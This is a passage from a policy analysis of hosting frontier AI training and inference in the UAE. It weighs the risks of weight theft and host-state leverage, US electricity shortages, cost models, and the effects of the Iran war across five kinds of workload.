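Brookings asks "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions". It considers theft, sabotage, physical attack, the reach of local law, and dependence on the host, and concludes that none of these risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable. It counts inference for research as part of developing a frontier model, so a site that generates practice data belongs with the training sites in its analysis.

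Beyond the risk to secrecy, Brookings raises the problem of dependence. If American companies do a large share of their training in one foreign country, the host could use that as leverage in a dispute. Brookings compares this, with reservations, to the world's reliance on chip factories in Taiwan, and warns that the United States could end up with new commitments to defend the sites.

Brookings plans to publish papers comparing risks across countries and workloads over nine months, starting in August 2026. The series would end around May 2027, shortly after G42's approval to receive chips expires. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google is one of the eight American companies on the UAE list, but Brookings says the conclusions are the authors' own.

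War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), by the Army veteran Kody McKinley, proposes specific conditions:

- Developers would keep frontier weights in hardware-protected enclaves, with independent checks of the hardware.
- American auditors would be able to review a log of every access.
- Contracts would automatically cut a site's computing power if restricted vendors, people or countries gained access to it.
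- Work would move to sites in allied countries if one failed.

The enclaves would have to resist the cheap hardware attacks of 2025. The automatic cuts are a better idea, but McKinley directs them at companies and people that Washington already restricts. To protect a developer from the host, a contract would have to treat an unannounced visit by State Security as a violation, and Abu Dhabi would be unlikely to sign such a contract.

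### Whether the United States has enough power

The best argument for training abroad is that American developers may not have enough electricity at home. In 2025 Anthropic forecast that it would need a 2 GW data centre to develop a single advanced model in 2027, and a 5 GW one in 2028. It expected all frontier training in the United States to need 20 to 25 GW by 2028.

If that forecast is right, Stargate UAE is too small to solve the problem. The 200 MW due at the end of 2026 would be a tenth of the power needed to train one model in 2027. The full gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects around January 2028, would be a fifth of the power needed to train one model that year and 4 to 5 per cent of the American total. Anthropic was campaigning for faster permits when it published these numbers, so they may be too high, but lower demand would also make it easier to train in the United States.

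The full 5 GW campus could make a significant difference, but it has no firm completion date and would probably be split between several sites.

Electricity in the United States is hard to get quickly. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, new power projects in 2024 waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid and another 35 months to begin commercial operation. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average, and the turbine maker GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Some states are considering a halt to new data centres, according to Brookings, and some counties have already imposed one.

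Developers have avoided part of the wait by generating power on site, mostly with gas. OpenAI used some gas turbines at its campus in Abilene, Texas, and switched on the first 147 MW in 13 months. On-site generation becomes harder at several gigawatts because turbines are scarce and builders have little experience at that size.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large data centre took 24 months to build in the United States and 22 in the UAE before the war. They also modelled the value of a 100 MW site in ten countries over 12 years. The UAE came first, with a 3.5 per cent advantage over the United States. On a site worth roughly $10 billion, that is

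0.035 × $10 billion = $350 million.

If the loss grows in proportion to capacity, a developer that built a gigawatt at home would give up about $3.5 billion over 12 years. That is less than a tenth of the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE to cost.

The UAE's advantage comes mostly from speed, which is possible because its government can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI. Cheap energy matters less than is commonly thought. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million.

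Finland and Canada ranked just behind the United States. A developer that could not get enough electricity in the United States could therefore train in another democracy and give up only part of the financial benefit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly recommend that a coalition of democracies build together so that the United States does not rely solely on Gulf autocracies.

### What the war did to the Gulf's advantages

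Phillips-Robins and colleagues also tested how the war with Iran could change their ranking. They call the results highly uncertain because good data are scarce.

| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in building costs, excluding computers | War insurance a year, as a share of construction and equipment costs | Value of a UAE site compared with a US one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5 per cent higher |
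| Short war | 6 months | 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent lower |
| Prolonged war | 12 months | 20 per cent | 1 per cent | 7.8 per cent lower |

The first halls at Stargate UAE have been delayed by about three months, less than in either war scenario. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work there "never stopped". But construction of those halls began well before the war, so they are a poor guide to sites where it has not started. The Just Security article, two of whose authors worked on the same model, accepts that satellite images show progress but says the war almost certainly slowed it. A ceasefire had collapsed by July 2026, which makes the prolonged scenario more plausible.

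Insurance could cost far more than the prolonged-war scenario assumes, which is 1 per cent of the $7.6 billion first phase, or $76 million a year. One estimate in the Carnegie paper puts war cover in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, 19 times the prewar price. Covering the whole first phase at that rate would cost $380 million. Owners may insure only part of a site, and insurers have reduced the amount they will cover.

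Protection will raise costs. One of Reuters' sources expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Developers may also find it harder to keep staff. According to Just Security, one workforce report estimated that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workers had studied there, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the United States. If foreign engineers leave, a developer will struggle to find enough trusted people for repairs.

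### Five kinds of work

Few people in the dispute have commented on individual workloads, so the last column of the table relies partly on their general arguments and on what companies already do.

| Work at the foreign site | What it exposes to the host | Main safeguard | Who accepts or rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving an older model | Finished weights that newer models have overtaken; users' conversations | A small guarded room and a cap on outgoing data | The White House advisers and the companies accept it; no sceptic named here rejects it outright |
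| Serving the newest model | The developer's best finished weights; users' conversations | The same, plus encrypted computing | Oracle's chairman promises it; McKinley accepts it with enclaves and American audits; Just Security's authors see a growing risk of theft |
| Generating reinforcement-learning data | Every weight of an unreleased model, again after each update | A low cap on outgoing data; checks on the results at home | Brookings groups it with training; the supporters do not discuss it separately |
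| One part of a split run | Some layers and their optimizer state, or the whole model if every site holds a copy | A small foreign share and encrypted links | The draft SL5 Standard forbids live links between sites; no developer has announced such a run across borders |
| A full training run | Weights, optimizer state, checkpoints, code and data | Vetted builders and staff, encrypted computing, a way to wipe the site | An American official thought the top training site could be in the UAE by 2029; the Institute for Progress prefers American soil; researchers at RAND and elsewhere warn of theft |

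A site that generates practice data may look like an ordinary inference site, but it holds a complete unreleased model. A site that trains a tenth of the layers holds only that tenth, so the risk does not rise steadily from serving to training.

### Where the sides part

Supporters expect the Gulf states' interest in American chips and protection to keep them from misusing their physical access to the sites. Sceptics doubt that this interest will last. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy analyst, told Axios that the Gulf states are "always going to be hedging their bets" between Washington and Beijing. Both sides could be right at different times, since the Carnegie model assumes that a data centre operates for 12 years, and a host with strong reasons to cooperate in 2027 may have fewer in 2035.

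New evidence could most easily change minds about whether hardware can resist attackers with physical access. The 2025 supporters relied on audits and American operators, so broken encryption did not directly refute them. McKinley's proposal depends on enclaves and would fail if the host state could forge a chip's report about itself. If chipmakers sold processors that withstood physical attacks, many of the sceptics' objections to serving models abroad would weaken.

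Supporters' arguments depend more on detecting theft than sceptics' do, because the threat of losing chips deters only a host that expects to be caught. Al Otaiba's audits would probably miss the secret copying of a model's weights.

Before the war, a developer that trained its models at home lost a small financial advantage and about two months. After the war it may lose nothing, unless the United States runs short of electricity. That possible shortage is the weak point in Amodei's position, since he wants democracies to stay ahead and his company forecasts enormous demand. The Institute for Progress has a similar problem, because it wants frontier training at home but says the American energy system is not ready for multi-gigawatt clusters. Both positions require the United States or other democracies to build much faster.

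A developer could also serve Gulf and Asian users from Abu Dhabi and train on the chips in the United States that had been serving them. The host could then physically access only finished models, and the developer could decide how old a model had to be before sending it. There may be enough inference work to fill the Abu Dhabi data centers. In a McKinsey projection cited by Brookings, inference uses more energy than training from 2027, although the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI consider the trend unclear.
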